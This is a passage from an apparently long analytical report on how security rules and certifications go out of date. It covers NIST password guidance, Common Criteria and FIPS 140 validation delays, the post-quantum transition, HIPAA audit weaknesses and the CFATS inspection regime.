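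By this arithmetic, symbols were a substitute for frequent changes, so an organisation that required both went far beyond the guideline. The guideline was also closer to an outcome-based standard than a prescriptive one, since it capped the chance of a successful guess and let designers trade length, symbols and lockouts against each other. But people remembered the example rather than the cap. A few years later, *Guess again (and again and again)* (Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues) tested various password rules and described the example's combination of eight characters, four character types and a dictionary check as NIST's "requirements".

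### What regular changes achieve

The one in four chance in the earlier example covers only the first three months. When the password changes, the attacker can start again on the new one. If each password is random, the chance of missing all four in a year is three quarters to the fourth power, or 32 per cent, so the attacker has a 68 per cent chance of guessing at least one. Changing the password every day would only lower this to 63 per cent. Adding one random character would lower it to about 1 per cent, even if the password never changed, because there would be 94 times as many passwords to try.

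A better argument for regular changes is that they lock out somebody who already has the password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this with data from the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. They obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, with at least four consecutive passwords for each, and cracked as many as they could.

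For each of 7,752 accounts, they then tried to work out a later password from one they had already cracked. Their program made the small changes that people make, such as raising a digit by one, adding an exclamation mark or moving a block of characters from the end to the front. They used four fifths of the accounts to train it on which changes to try first, and tested it on the rest.

The program found the later password for 41 per cent of accounts, in under three seconds on average. That attack requires a copy of the new hash or a file encrypted with the new password. An attacker guessing at a login page gets only a few tries, but a list of 50 likely changes was enough to find the password for 17 per cent of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. For users who had made such a change before, the program's success rate was 63 per cent.

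The sample leaves out accounts where the researchers had no cracked password to start from, and those users may have been more careful. Even if the attack had failed on all of those accounts, it would have worked on about 31 per cent of the total. But the later password was not always the one that directly followed the cracked one, which probably made the program's task harder.

The compulsory changes defeated this attack on 59 per cent of the accounts tested. That helps if a thief wants to keep reading someone's email for months. But a password stolen at a random point in a 90-day period stays valid for another 45 days on average, and a thief who copies everything on the first day is unaffected when the password expires.

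This benefit comes with a burden on users. Singer and Anderson cite a study at the US Federal Aviation Administration, where staff had up to 20 passwords with different rules and expiry dates. They coped by leaving themselves logged in, sharing passwords and writing them down. The two rules may also work against each other. In the North Carolina data, the program broke 54 per cent of the accounts with the weakest fifth of passwords and 22 per cent of those in the next fifth, but at least 40 per cent in each of the three strongest groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who put effort into a strong password are reluctant to do it again three months later, though they say this needs more testing.

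### Symbols or length

NIST estimated that a 16-character password with no other rules had 30 bits of entropy, the same as an eight-character password that passed every check. Kelley and colleagues compared the two. Between August 2010 and January 2011, they paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to create a password under one of seven sets of rules. Most participants had to imagine that an attacker had broken into their email account and that they needed a new password. The researchers then calculated how many guesses cracking programs would need to find each of 12,000 passwords.

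The 16-character rule gave excellent protection compared with the others. NIST's estimate was only very weakly related to how hard the passwords were to guess. *Of Passwords and People* (Egelman, Komanduri and colleagues, 2011), a related study of five sets of rules, had already found that several common beliefs about symbols and password strength were wrong. NIST lists that study among its publications, so it had this evidence six years before it changed its advice.

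These passwords protected imaginary accounts, and people may take more care with real ones. The North Carolina accounts were real and gave staff access to payroll and email. Their passwords had to have at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. Zhang and colleagues still cracked 61 per cent of them with two computers, although the university had hashed them with an old method that is easy to attack.

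Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Recommendations for Stronger, More Usable Passwords*, reached much the same conclusion with newer methods. They found that requiring several types of character may add very little protection against expert attackers, or even reduce it. For valuable accounts, they recommend a minimum length plus a minimum strength, which software estimates as the user types a password.

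Length alone isn't enough either. *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* reports that some users picked very easily guessed passwords when length was the only requirement. A blocklist, which rejects common or stolen passwords, blocks some of these. But when Singer and Anderson tried one with about 90 million entries, it rejected so many choices that frustrated users typed things at random until the system accepted one.

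All of these studies measured how easily a password could be guessed, and none counted break-ins. NIST now notes that phishing and software that records keystrokes work equally well on simple and complex passwords. Better password rules can do little against those attacks, which is one reason Cyber Essentials strongly emphasizes multi-factor login.

### From "should not" to "shall not"

In June 2017 NIST replaced the old guideline and told agencies that they "should not" require a mix of characters or periodic changes. In a standard, "should not" is only a recommendation, so an agency could keep both rules and still comply.

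The next edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), turned the advice into a prohibition. Systems "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules" and "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". They must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

The 2025 edition replaces the old rules with several others:

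- A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only protection, or eight if the user also needs a second factor.
- The system must check each new password against a blocklist and explain any rejection.
- It must limit the number of failed attempts.
- It must let people use password managers, programs that create and remember passwords for them.

The limit on attempts also addresses Singer and Anderson's problem. If an attacker gets only a few guesses, the blocklist needs only the passwords they would try first, and Temoshok and colleagues say a huge list adds little security. The new appendix also drops the entropy estimate and uses length as the main measure of password strength.

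The revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST (2025). Temoshok and colleagues published the drafts in December 2022 and August 2024 and the final text on 31 July 2025. The comments covered four volumes on digital identity, including face recognition and forged documents, so passwords weren't the only cause of the delay. Still, the prohibition came almost 15 years after the North Carolina study, and the milder advice of 2017 almost seven years after it. Burr and colleagues had said in their appendix that NIST wanted data on the passwords people choose, and by 2010 researchers had a leaked list of more than 30 million from the company RockYou.

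### Why the copies remain

NIST wrote the guideline for federal agencies, though it doesn't apply to national security systems without special approval. Others may adopt it voluntarily, so a company that copied the old rules into its policy, or an auditor who copied them into a checklist, doesn't have to follow the new edition. Even for government computers, the chain that Singer and Anderson traced ran through NASA's rules, a set of federal settings and a Microsoft product, and changing NIST's text would not have changed any of them.

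The number of copies matters because a firm often has to satisfy several at once. A supplier's password rules might depend on its own written policy, its software settings, an auditor's checklist, an insurer's questionnaire and a contract with a large customer. If any one of these still contains the 90-day rule, staff have to keep changing their passwords. Suppose that, some years after the evidence changes, each has an 80 per cent chance of having dropped the rule. If they change independently, the chance that all five have dropped it is only 33 per cent, so about two thirds of such suppliers would still have to enforce it. The real proportion would probably be lower, because the people who keep these documents watch each other.

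The move to "shall not" matters because a supplier can no longer follow both NIST's guideline and a customer's 90-day rule. Under the 2017 edition it could, so nobody had to notice the disagreement. Under the 2025 edition, someone has to ask the customer to change the contract, or get an exception. This helps only where an organisation has to follow the guideline.

Software defaults can spread an outdated rule even when nobody has written it down. Secure Ideas (2018), a company that tests clients' security, often criticised weak password policies, and some clients replied that they were using Microsoft's default complexity rules. Others said NIST no longer required complex passwords. Secure Ideas thought many people had misunderstood the new guideline, including those who took it to mean that a simple eight-character password was now good enough. Anyone who drops the symbol rule without adding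 a blocklist or a longer minimum length has adopted only the easier part of the revision, and may end up with weaker passwords than before.

Organisations also differ in how much a bad rule harms them. Research by Florêncio and Herley, cited by Kelley and colleagues, found that the strictest password policies were often at organisations that don't have to compete on customer service, rather than at those with the most valuable assets. An online shop with irritating password rules loses sales, whereas a university's staff have to put up with them. Managers also have little reason to relax a policy. A manager who drops the 90-day rule may have to explain why if thieves later get in, but one who keeps it is unlikely to be blamed for the time staff spend choosing new passwords.

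A copied rule is much harder to correct than one that refers to a single source, such as CISA's list of exploited flaws. If a contract required suppliers to follow the current edition of NIST's guideline, its password rules would have changed in 2025 without renegotiation, but the customer would also have to accept any mistakes in NIST's next edition.

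## Certified products: Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Cyber Essentials and PCI DSS certify organisations, but governments also run schemes that certify products. The two best known are Common Criteria and FIPS 140. Common Criteria is an international standard that covers products from firewalls to devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. FIPS 140 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. In both schemes, a laboratory tests one fixed version of a product against a written specification, and a government body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. This makes the certificate precise, but any later change, including a security fix, makes the product differ from the version the laboratory tested.

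### From the Ware Report to commercial laboratories

Both schemes owe a good deal to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. Government departments and defence contractors had begun to share computers among many users, and a task force chaired by Willis Ware considered how to keep classified information safe on them. The Ware Report recommended three checks, which Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, compare with modern practice:

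- Design certification tests whether a product's safeguards work and are good enough together.
- Installation certification checks that the safeguards are working where the product is in use, and that the staff's procedures support them.
- Recertification repeats some of this from time to time, "as indicated by operational circumstances".

The Defense Department built on these ideas in the Orange Book, its 1985 criteria for trusted computers, and the NSA evaluated products against it. Common Criteria later replaced the Orange Book, which also influenced FIPS 140. Murdoch and colleagues point out that all three schemes certify only a product's design, not how a customer has set it up.

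The newer schemes also changed who does the testing. The NSA tested products for the government that would use them. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, so vendors have a reason to prefer a lenient tester, as merchants do with PCI DSS assessors. A government body reads the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate, and it can withdraw the laboratory's licence. In 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where one had done so, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business.

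Common Criteria leaves much of the specification to the vendor, who writes a "security target" that defines the product and its security claims. Vendors usually start from a template for that type of product, called a protection profile. The laboratory then checks the claims at one of seven evaluation assurance levels. A higher level means closer scrutiny of the design, the testing and the vendor's development process, but it does not mean that the product has more safeguards. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, cite a version of Windows that passed at level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. They estimate that a certificate takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

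FIPS 140 is more prescriptive than Common Criteria. A module must use algorithms that NIST has approved and meet the requirements for one of four levels. NIST runs the validation programme with its Canadian counterpart, and federal agencies must use validated modules when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information. Vaughan's *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53* quotes NIST's position that unvalidated cryptography provides "no protection", so data encrypted with it count as plain text.

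### Do higher assurance levels mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and looked for known flaws in the products. Their program compared the titles on the certificates with the American government's database of software flaws, which lists the maker, name and version of each affected product in a standard format. The program accepted a match only if the maker was identical, the version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked its results for 100 certificates by hand and found 89 per cent of the matches correct.

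The program linked at least one flaw to 362 certificates, about 7 per cent of the total. About 41 per cent of the flaws were already public when the product got its certificate. Some vendors may have fixed them before the evaluation, but the public documents don't list which fixes a certified product includes.

The researchers then took the flaws that became public while a certificate was valid and asked whether products with stricter evaluations had fewer or milder ones. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Besides the overall level, they tested the separate requirements that make it up. These are some of the results:

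| Part of the evaluation | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management | −0.08 | −0.35 |

The strictness of a product's evaluation was almost unrelated to its number of flaws, but products with stricter evaluations tended to have less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong, though "moderate" seems fairer, since a correlation of −0.28 means the assurance level accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in severity rankings.

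The near-zero correlation between strictness of evaluation and number of flaws is weak evidence that strict evaluation is useless. The program found database entries for only 13 per cent of the certificates, so most products would show no flaws whatever their quality. The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. The study found only two distinct flaws for all smart cards, because card makers don't usually report flaws to the database, and it left smart cards out of the correlations.

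The severity figure has other problems. It can only include products with at least one flaw, and its reported statistical significance implies about 200 such products. The correlations don't adjust for the type of product. If vendors mostly seek high levels for simple, specialised devices, those devices might have milder flaws regardless of certification. Severity scores also don't reflect whether anyone exploits a flaw.

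The study also does not compare certified products with uncertified ones, though it does compare the types of flaw in certified products with those in open-source software. The types were similar, with memory errors and poor input checking among the most common.

Common Criteria lets a vendor make minor changes without a new evaluation, through a "maintenance update". The researchers read 25 updates to products in which someone had found a flaw after certification. One of them, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. The scheme requires vendors to watch a flaw database, so at least one check had failed. Another update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to ensure it stayed switched off. Several dismissed flaws as outside the evaluated part of the product, for reasons set out only in confidential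 analyses. These are anecdotes from a small sample, but they show that a certificate can remain valid while its holder leaves known flaws in place.

The public certification documents do help after a flaw is found. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips generated keys. An affected Austrian health company had already warned all EU governments in June. The warning named two affected products but not the chip's maker, and Estonia learned only in September that the flaw affected its identity cards, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote electronically. A smart card's certificate usually refers to the certificate of the chip inside it. Janovsky and colleagues' program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and, by following these references, found 119 more that referred to them.

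### Two certified devices that failed

Shops' chip card terminals had to keep the customer's PIN secret, because a thief who had it could withdraw cash with a cloned card. The protection profile required a terminal to resist any device added to record PINs. Murdoch, Anderson and Saar Drimer bought the Ingenico i3300, a widely used model that had passed an evaluation under this profile. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) reported that a person with basic technical skills could record PINs and card details from it using cheap materials, without setting off its defences. Criminals were already making similar attacks.

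When the researchers asked to see the evaluation report, APACS, which had approved the terminal, refused to provide it or to name the laboratory. It denied that the evaluation was defective and kept the terminals in use. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency then responsible for Common Criteria certificates in the UK, explained that reports on certified products have to be public, but this terminal was only "Common Criteria evaluated", not "Common Criteria certified". GCHQ did not object to that wording. A licensed laboratory had tested the terminal and APACS had approved it, so no government body had read the report.

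This terminal therefore had the scheme's name without its main safeguard against lenient laboratories, which makes the case weaker evidence against Common Criteria itself than it first appears. But the problem went beyond one misleading label, because both the Ingenico and a second model that the researchers broke had passed Visa's separate approval scheme. Drimer and colleagues suspected that no small, cheap terminal could have met the requirements. If they were right, the laboratories passed products that could not have complied.

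The banks chose which terminals to approve, but customers could bear the loss when one failed. In fraud disputes, banks cited certification as evidence that the customer must have been careless or dishonest. Drimer and colleagues proposed that the government body that licenses the laboratories should pay anyone who finds a flaw in a product the public has to rely on, with a reward of $10,000 per flaw for level 3 and $100,000 for level 4. The regulator would then lose money when a laboratory was careless, much as a shop with an old terminal did after the liability shift for chip cards.

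The second failure involved a device with a real certificate. The IBM 4758 was an add-on computer card that banks used to store their most valuable keys. It had the highest FIPS 140 level, and its layers of sensors made physical tampering extremely difficult. The evaluation covered the hardware and the core software, but not the IBM program that ran on top and enforced the rules banks cared about, such as the rule that no single employee could obtain the most sensitive keys.

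Bond found a way around that rule in 2001. The program still supported an older, weaker type of key for compatibility, which let one person extract the strong keys without touching the physical defences. The FIPS 140 certificate was correct about everything it covered. The Ware Report had warned in 1970 that tests might not be able to establish the boundary between certified and uncertified parts of a system.

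A similar gap probably led to the Target breach, where the payment network should have been separate from the rest of the network but wasn't. Vendors can also benefit from drawing the boundary narrowly, since a smaller evaluation is cheaper and finds fewer faults. Janovsky and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that vendors do this deliberately, but they give an example of a narrow evaluation, in which the evaluators of a certified network camera assumed that no attacker could connect to its local network.

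IBM may have learned from the 4758. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 includes a later model, the 4770, and its entry lists the same family of software, which suggests that the evaluation now covers that software.

### What happens when a vendor fixes a flaw

NIST is often asked whether a module loses its validation when a security flaw is fixed. *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated 4 December 2026) explains that the original version stays validated but the fixed version is not validated, because no laboratory has tested the new code. NIST still strongly recommends installing the fix. The vendor should then have a laboratory test the new version quickly and submit it through an expedited process for published flaws. But NIST leaves the decision to each organisation, since the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority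 to make it.

A federal agency can therefore face two rules it can't follow at once. CISA may give it three days to fix a flaw in an encryption product, and the fixed module may count as no protection under NIST's policy. NIST's advice on fixes makes the sensible choice fairly clear, but an auditor with a checklist may still ask for the certificate. Vaughan, who works on compliance for federal systems, says people often ask whether newer encryption is more secure than the validated kind. He answers that "fundamentally, it doesn't matter", and that they should raise their concerns and then meet the requirement. This is reasonable advice to a contractor, who can't rewrite the standard, but it leaves the people best placed to notice an outdated requirement still having to follow it.

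Vendors also have a reason to leave old code alone. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* found that 324 of 415 modules validated under FIPS 140-3, the current edition, had no recorded public update since validation (78 per cent). Peter Hesse blamed the rules in a comment on the post. He argued that a vendor that changes its code faces high costs and a wait of a year or more, so "leaving the bug alone is the cheap move".

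The 78 per cent figure doesn't show how many modules contain unfixed flaws. Some modules needed no changes, and some certificates were probably too recent for an update. Some vendors may also have released fixes without asking NIST to validate them. Hesse similarly complains that a module nobody has touched since 2019 looks the same on NIST's lists as one that its vendor has patched eleven times.

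Even the expedited process may not keep up with a module that needs frequent fixes. Suppose validation takes three months and researchers find a new flaw every three months. Each version would be validated on the day the next fix came out, so a customer who always installed the latest fix would never run a validated version. As AI tools find more flaws, more vendors will come closer to needing fixes this often.

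### How long validation takes

For most of the life of FIPS 140-2, the previous edition, validation took between six months and a year, according to eSecurity Planet's *The U.S. Is Falling Behind on Encryption Standards*. NIST issued FIPS 140-3 in March 2019 and began accepting modules in September 2020. The wait for validation under the new edition was 647 days by October 2023 and 728 days by May 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors get certified.

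NIST responded in mid-2024 with interim validation. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, from the module-testing company atsec, describes the terms. Reviewers examined submissions less rigorously, and certificates lasted two years rather than five. Only vendors that had already chosen this option could submit, and they had until 1 December 2024. NIST planned to return to normal certificates in 2025. The earliest interim certificates should have started to expire around the middle of 2026, so vendors that still want a certificate need a full review.

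On 30 November 2026 NIST had 181 modules in process and listed 172 of them by name, all under FIPS 140-3. The count below groups those 172 by the stages defined in NIST's *Modules In Process*.

| Stage | Who has to act | Modules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying the fee | Laboratory and NIST's billing office | 3 |
| Answering first comments | Laboratory | 13 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | NIST | 13 |
| Under review | NIST | 69 |
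| Answering the reviewers' comments | Laboratory | 52 |
| Checking those answers | NIST | 19 |
| Final check | NIST and laboratory | 3 |

Waiting for a reviewer used to take up most of the time in FIPS 140 validation. The website sec-certs, which Janovsky and colleagues set up, tracks each module through the process. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module that reached the final stage in June 2026 records 377 days in the process, 329 of them waiting for a reviewer. The site also lists an Intel module that reached that stage in May after 341 days, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer.

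The wait now looks much shorter. Of the 13 modules waiting for a reviewer in November, nine had joined that stage since 28 October, and the other four all came from SK hynix. None of the 69 modules under review had been at that stage for more than four months. Once a reviewer started, the Amazon and Intel modules needed another 48 and 91 days respectively. On these figures, a new submission might take around half a year. The estimate is rough because NIST's list gives only the date each module entered its current stage, and it excludes the laboratory's own testing, which comes first.

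Independent review causes part of the delay. The laboratories work for the vendors, so NIST's reviewers check the laboratories' work, and interim validation shortened the queue by weakening that check.

### The post-quantum switch

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. NIST has approved post-quantum standards based on different mathematics. The change matters before such a computer exists because an adversary can collect encrypted data now and decrypt them later, as the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) warns. This executive order, signed in June, tells federal agencies to move to the new standards. According to Corsec's *Security Archives*, they must do so for critical uses by 2030 and 2031, and the order names FIPS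 140-3 and its validation programme.

In December the threat became more pressing. On the 2nd, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, ahead of a 1 January deadline in its own list of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are mathematical and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma,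 2026) reports that they are restricting access to the research.

FIPS 140 testing could not have caught this weakness. A laboratory checks that a module implements an approved algorithm correctly, but a mathematical weakness in the algorithm affects even correct implementations. The certificate stays valid until NIST withdraws the algorithm.

NIST has a procedure for phasing out old algorithms, with published dates. For example, after 31 December 2023 it stopped accepting modules that used Triple-DES, an old cipher, to encrypt data. Modules with FIPS 140-3 certificates that still did so were due to move to a "historical" list the next day, but NIST did not apply this step to modules with FIPS 140-2 certificates. For some older methods of agreeing on keys, 18 months passed between the last submissions and the move to the historical list. Password rules lacked revision triggers like these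 for years. Such dates suit an algorithm that weakens gradually, but they are much too slow when a serious weakness is discovered suddenly.

Until NIST acts, the rules favour the less secure choice. An agency that keeps using a validated module with a weakened algorithm still counts as protecting its data. If it moves early to a post-quantum module that has no certificate yet, it counts as sending its data in plain text. Products can partly avoid this problem by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Corsec expects vendors to add such hybrids, but changing a validated module to add one raises the same problem as fixing it.

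Post-quantum modules wait in the same queue as all the others. Three modules on NIST's November list refer to post-quantum cryptography in their names. Two of them, from Code Siren, had been waiting since July for their laboratory to answer comments. Other modules on the list may include the new algorithms without mentioning them in their names.

If validation takes half a year, a module submitted in early December 2026 will get its certificate around June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch. The certificate will arrive in December 2027 if validation takes as long as it did for the Amazon module, and in December 2028 at the pace of May 2024. All three dates are well before the 2030 deadline, but these dates hold only if the queue doesn't grow, and it probably will if hundreds of vendors submit new versions at once.

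Equipment that can't change its algorithm is a bigger problem. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Banks can change a payment card's cipher by issuing new cards, but a router with its cryptography fixed in hardware may need replacing.

NIST could shorten the wait by bringing back interim validation or relying more on automated tests. Hesse points out that NIST already tests algorithms automatically, and suggests repeating those tests after every fix and publishing how old each certificate is. Waiting for a separate certificate can also delay a module that has passed its tests. Geomys develops the cryptographic module for the programming language Go. In February 2026 its latest module, which includes post-quantum algorithms, had passed all its algorithm and functional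 tests, but Geomys could not submit it because the module's source of random numbers was still awaiting its own certificate.

A module can pass the algorithm tests and still be unsafe. The IBM 4758's weakness, for example, was in the software around the cryptography. But for agencies whose current algorithms are weak, an undetected flaw in a new module may well be the smaller risk. NIST could let them use a post-quantum module as soon as it passes the automated tests and complete the review afterwards, as it already recommends for security fixes.

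## Hospitals and chemical plants: flexible rules that went out of date

PCI DSS, FIPS 140 and the old password rules all prescribed particular controls and fell behind in places, but more flexible rules can go out of date too. Two American examples are HIPAA's security rule, which protects electronic health records, and the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which covered plants holding dangerous chemicals until 2023. Both left much of the choice of method to the organisations they covered, and both went out of date, though less because of their wording than because of the guidance, audits and laws that the wording relied on.

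### How HIPAA leaves the choice open

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the security rule in 2003. It requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards and labels each specific measure "required" or "addressable". Every organisation must adopt the required measures, such as a unique identifier for each user. An organisation must assess whether each addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own circumstances, and adopt it if so. If not, the organisation must write down why and use an equivalent alternative where that would be reasonable.

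Encryption of stored records is addressable. In 2003, a rural clinic that kept its records on one offline computer in a locked room could reasonably have written that the lock was enough. If its staff now take the records home on laptops, that reasoning no longer holds, and the same rule requires the clinic to encrypt them. The clinic's duty to assess its own risks keeps the rule current, as an annual review does for Cyber Essentials, so in principle HHS never has to change the text.

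HHS has changed the text very little. The biggest addition came from a 2009 law that extended the rule to business associates, the contractors that handle health records. The same law required HHS to audit organisations periodically and to issue annual guidance on the most effective technical safeguards. Since 2021, when HHS sets a penalty, it has also had to consider whether the organisation has followed recognised security practices for the past year. This gives newer outside standards some influence without a change to the rule's text.

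All this depends on organisations assessing their risks honestly, and on somebody checking that they do.

### Few audits and little follow-up

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA, audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017. HHS (2020) reported that most of them had failed to implement the requirements for risk analysis and risk management, which were supposed to keep the rule current.

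In *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), the HHS inspector general found that these audits covered at most eight of the 180 elements in OCR's own audit protocol. Two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the security rule. None concerned physical or technical safeguards, so an auditor would probably not have noticed if a hospital had no working access controls.

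OCR chose those two because its pilot audits of 115 organisations in 2011 and 2012 had shown that organisations struggled with them. An organisation that never analyses its risks can't make a sensible decision about any addressable measure, so checking these two elements can reveal more than one would expect from a check of 8 out of 180. But OCR checked them by reading documents that organisations sent in. It had also planned a smaller number of full on-site inspections, but had carried out none by June 2024.

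The audits reached very few organisations. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, according to Mitch and colleagues, so at the pace of 2016 and 2017 each could expect an audit about once in 10,000 years. OCR ran no audits from 2018 until at least mid-2024.

OCR identified serious compliance problems at more than 70 of the audited organisations. It opened follow-up reviews of three, and only one of those reviews concerned the security rule. It did not require any of the organisations to correct the problems. OCR told the inspector general that it had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance, and that organisations might refuse to take part if they had to fix what the auditors found. It also argued that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of correcting a problem. The inspector general disagreed, because an organisation that has paid a penalty still has to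 comply with the rule.

OCR rejected only one of the inspector general's four recommendations, which was to set standards for getting faults corrected promptly. The inspector general's office closed it as unimplemented on 15 July 2026. The office lists the other three as implemented, including one to extend audits to physical and technical safeguards, so later audits should cover more than paperwork.

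OCR blames a lack of money, and its staffing figures support this. Its letter in the inspector general's report gives the numbers of investigators and complaints, and the last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Fiscal year | Investigators | Complaints received | Complaints per investigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 130 | 11,426 | 88 |
| 2022 | 60 | 51,779 | 863 |
| 2023 | 91 | 46,401 | 510 |

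Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent while complaints quadrupled, though the complaints include civil rights cases, which OCR also handles. The letter also gives a rise in reports of large breaches from 2 to 721, but organisations had only just become obliged to report them in 2010.

OCR opens a review whenever an organisation reports a breach affecting 500 or more people, so a hospital is far more likely to have its security examined after it loses patients' data than before. PCI DSS has the same bias, though large merchants get an annual assessment.

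### What the breach figures can show

Reports of large health breaches rose by 87 per cent between 2016 and 2022, according to the inspector general. OCR received 732 reports in 2023, 17 per cent more than in 2022, so the number more than doubled in seven years. The 2023 breaches affected about 113 million people, a tenth of them in a single breach.

These totals don't show that HIPAA failed, because ransomware gangs were growing over the same period and nobody knows how many breaches hospitals would have suffered without the rule. Thaw's comparison of organisations under different rules is better evidence, but it ends in 2010, before most of this growth.

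The reporting rule makes hospitals even harder to compare because organisations have to report only breaches of "unsecured" health information, which excludes properly encrypted records. Suppose two hospitals each lose four laptops in a year, and each has one intruder who logs in with a stolen password. If the first encrypts its laptops and the second doesn't, the first reports one breach and the second five. A researcher using these reports would find that encryption cuts breaches by 80 per cent, although both hospitals had the same five incidents.

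Some of that 80 per cent is real, because a thief can't read an encrypted laptop without the key. But an intruder with a password sees the records decrypted, as staff do, and may reach every patient in the database. In October 2023, OCR said that hacking accounted for 77 per cent of the large breaches reported that year. Encrypting laptops would have prevented few of those, so a study that only counts reports will probably overstate how much encryption protects patients. Counting the people affected would be better, though a few very large breaches dominate that total.

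The exemption does give hospitals a good reason to encrypt, since they don't have to write to thousands of patients when an encrypted laptop is stolen. It works a little like the liability shift for chip cards, which also penalizes the weaker choice. But it rewards only encryption, and hospitals get no comparable relief for adding multi-factor login, which would protect better against a stolen password.

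### The proposal to make safeguards compulsory

In January 2025, HHS proposed making much of the HIPAA Security Rule prescriptive. Organisations would have to meet new and expanded requirements for encryption and multi-factor login, and keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their network. They would also need written verification of security from their business associates at least once a year. The law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* lists these among the proposed changes. *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025), from the law firm Alston & Bird, describes the proposed requirements as prescriptive and strict.

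The existing rule already requires hospitals to encrypt wherever that is reasonable, which by 2025 meant nearly everywhere. If organisations had been assessing their risks properly, a mandate would have changed little. By proposing one, regulators seem to have accepted that the assessments weren't producing the safeguards, which fits what the auditors found.

The proposal is not yet law. HHS has moved the projected date for a final version from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) says the rule may still go ahead "in some form".

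HHS's record on the related privacy rule suggests that July 2027 could be optimistic. In November 2026 it issued a set of changes to that rule, 5 years and 11 months after proposing them (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). At the same pace, the security changes would arrive in December 2030. The delay harms hospitals as well as patients, because a manager seeking money for multi-factor login can't yet tell the board that the law requires it.

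Slow rulemaking also means that if HHS named a particular encryption method or password length, hospitals could be stuck with it for years after researchers had found something better. HHS tried to avoid this by pointing to outside standards. Encryption would have to be consistent with "prevailing cryptographic standards", and passwords with "current authoritative source recommendations".

The EHR Association, which represents electronic health record vendors, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal neither names nor defines these sources. Its members have an interest in a narrower requirement because they would have to build products to meet it, but the objection is sound. NIST now forbids regular password changes, while other documents still require them. A hospital that picked the wrong document could fail an audit for following advice it reasonably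 thought authoritative. The word "prevailing" is also unclear when an algorithm has just been weakened, since most organisations may still be using it.

HHS could solve most of this by naming NIST's current edition, as a supplier's contract can, though NIST's own revisions can also take years.

### Chemical plants and the 2009 guidance

CFATS had much better checks than HIPAA. DHS, the department behind the federal patching deadlines, set the scheme up under a law passed for the 2007 budget, to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on the people nearby. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) describes how it worked:

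1. A facility that came to hold enough of any of more than 300 listed chemicals had 60 days to report it.
2. DHS decided whether the facility was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers.
3. The facility then had 120 days to submit an assessment of its vulnerabilities and a security plan.
4. DHS analysts reviewed the plan, and inspectors visited the site before DHS approved it.
5. Inspectors generally came back within 12 to 18 months to see whether the facility was following the plan. If it wasn't, it had to put things right by a set date or risk a fine.

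In early 2020, the scheme covered about 3,300 facilities and DHS had 136 inspectors, or one for every 24 facilities. OCR has fewer than 100 investigators for more than a million organisations.

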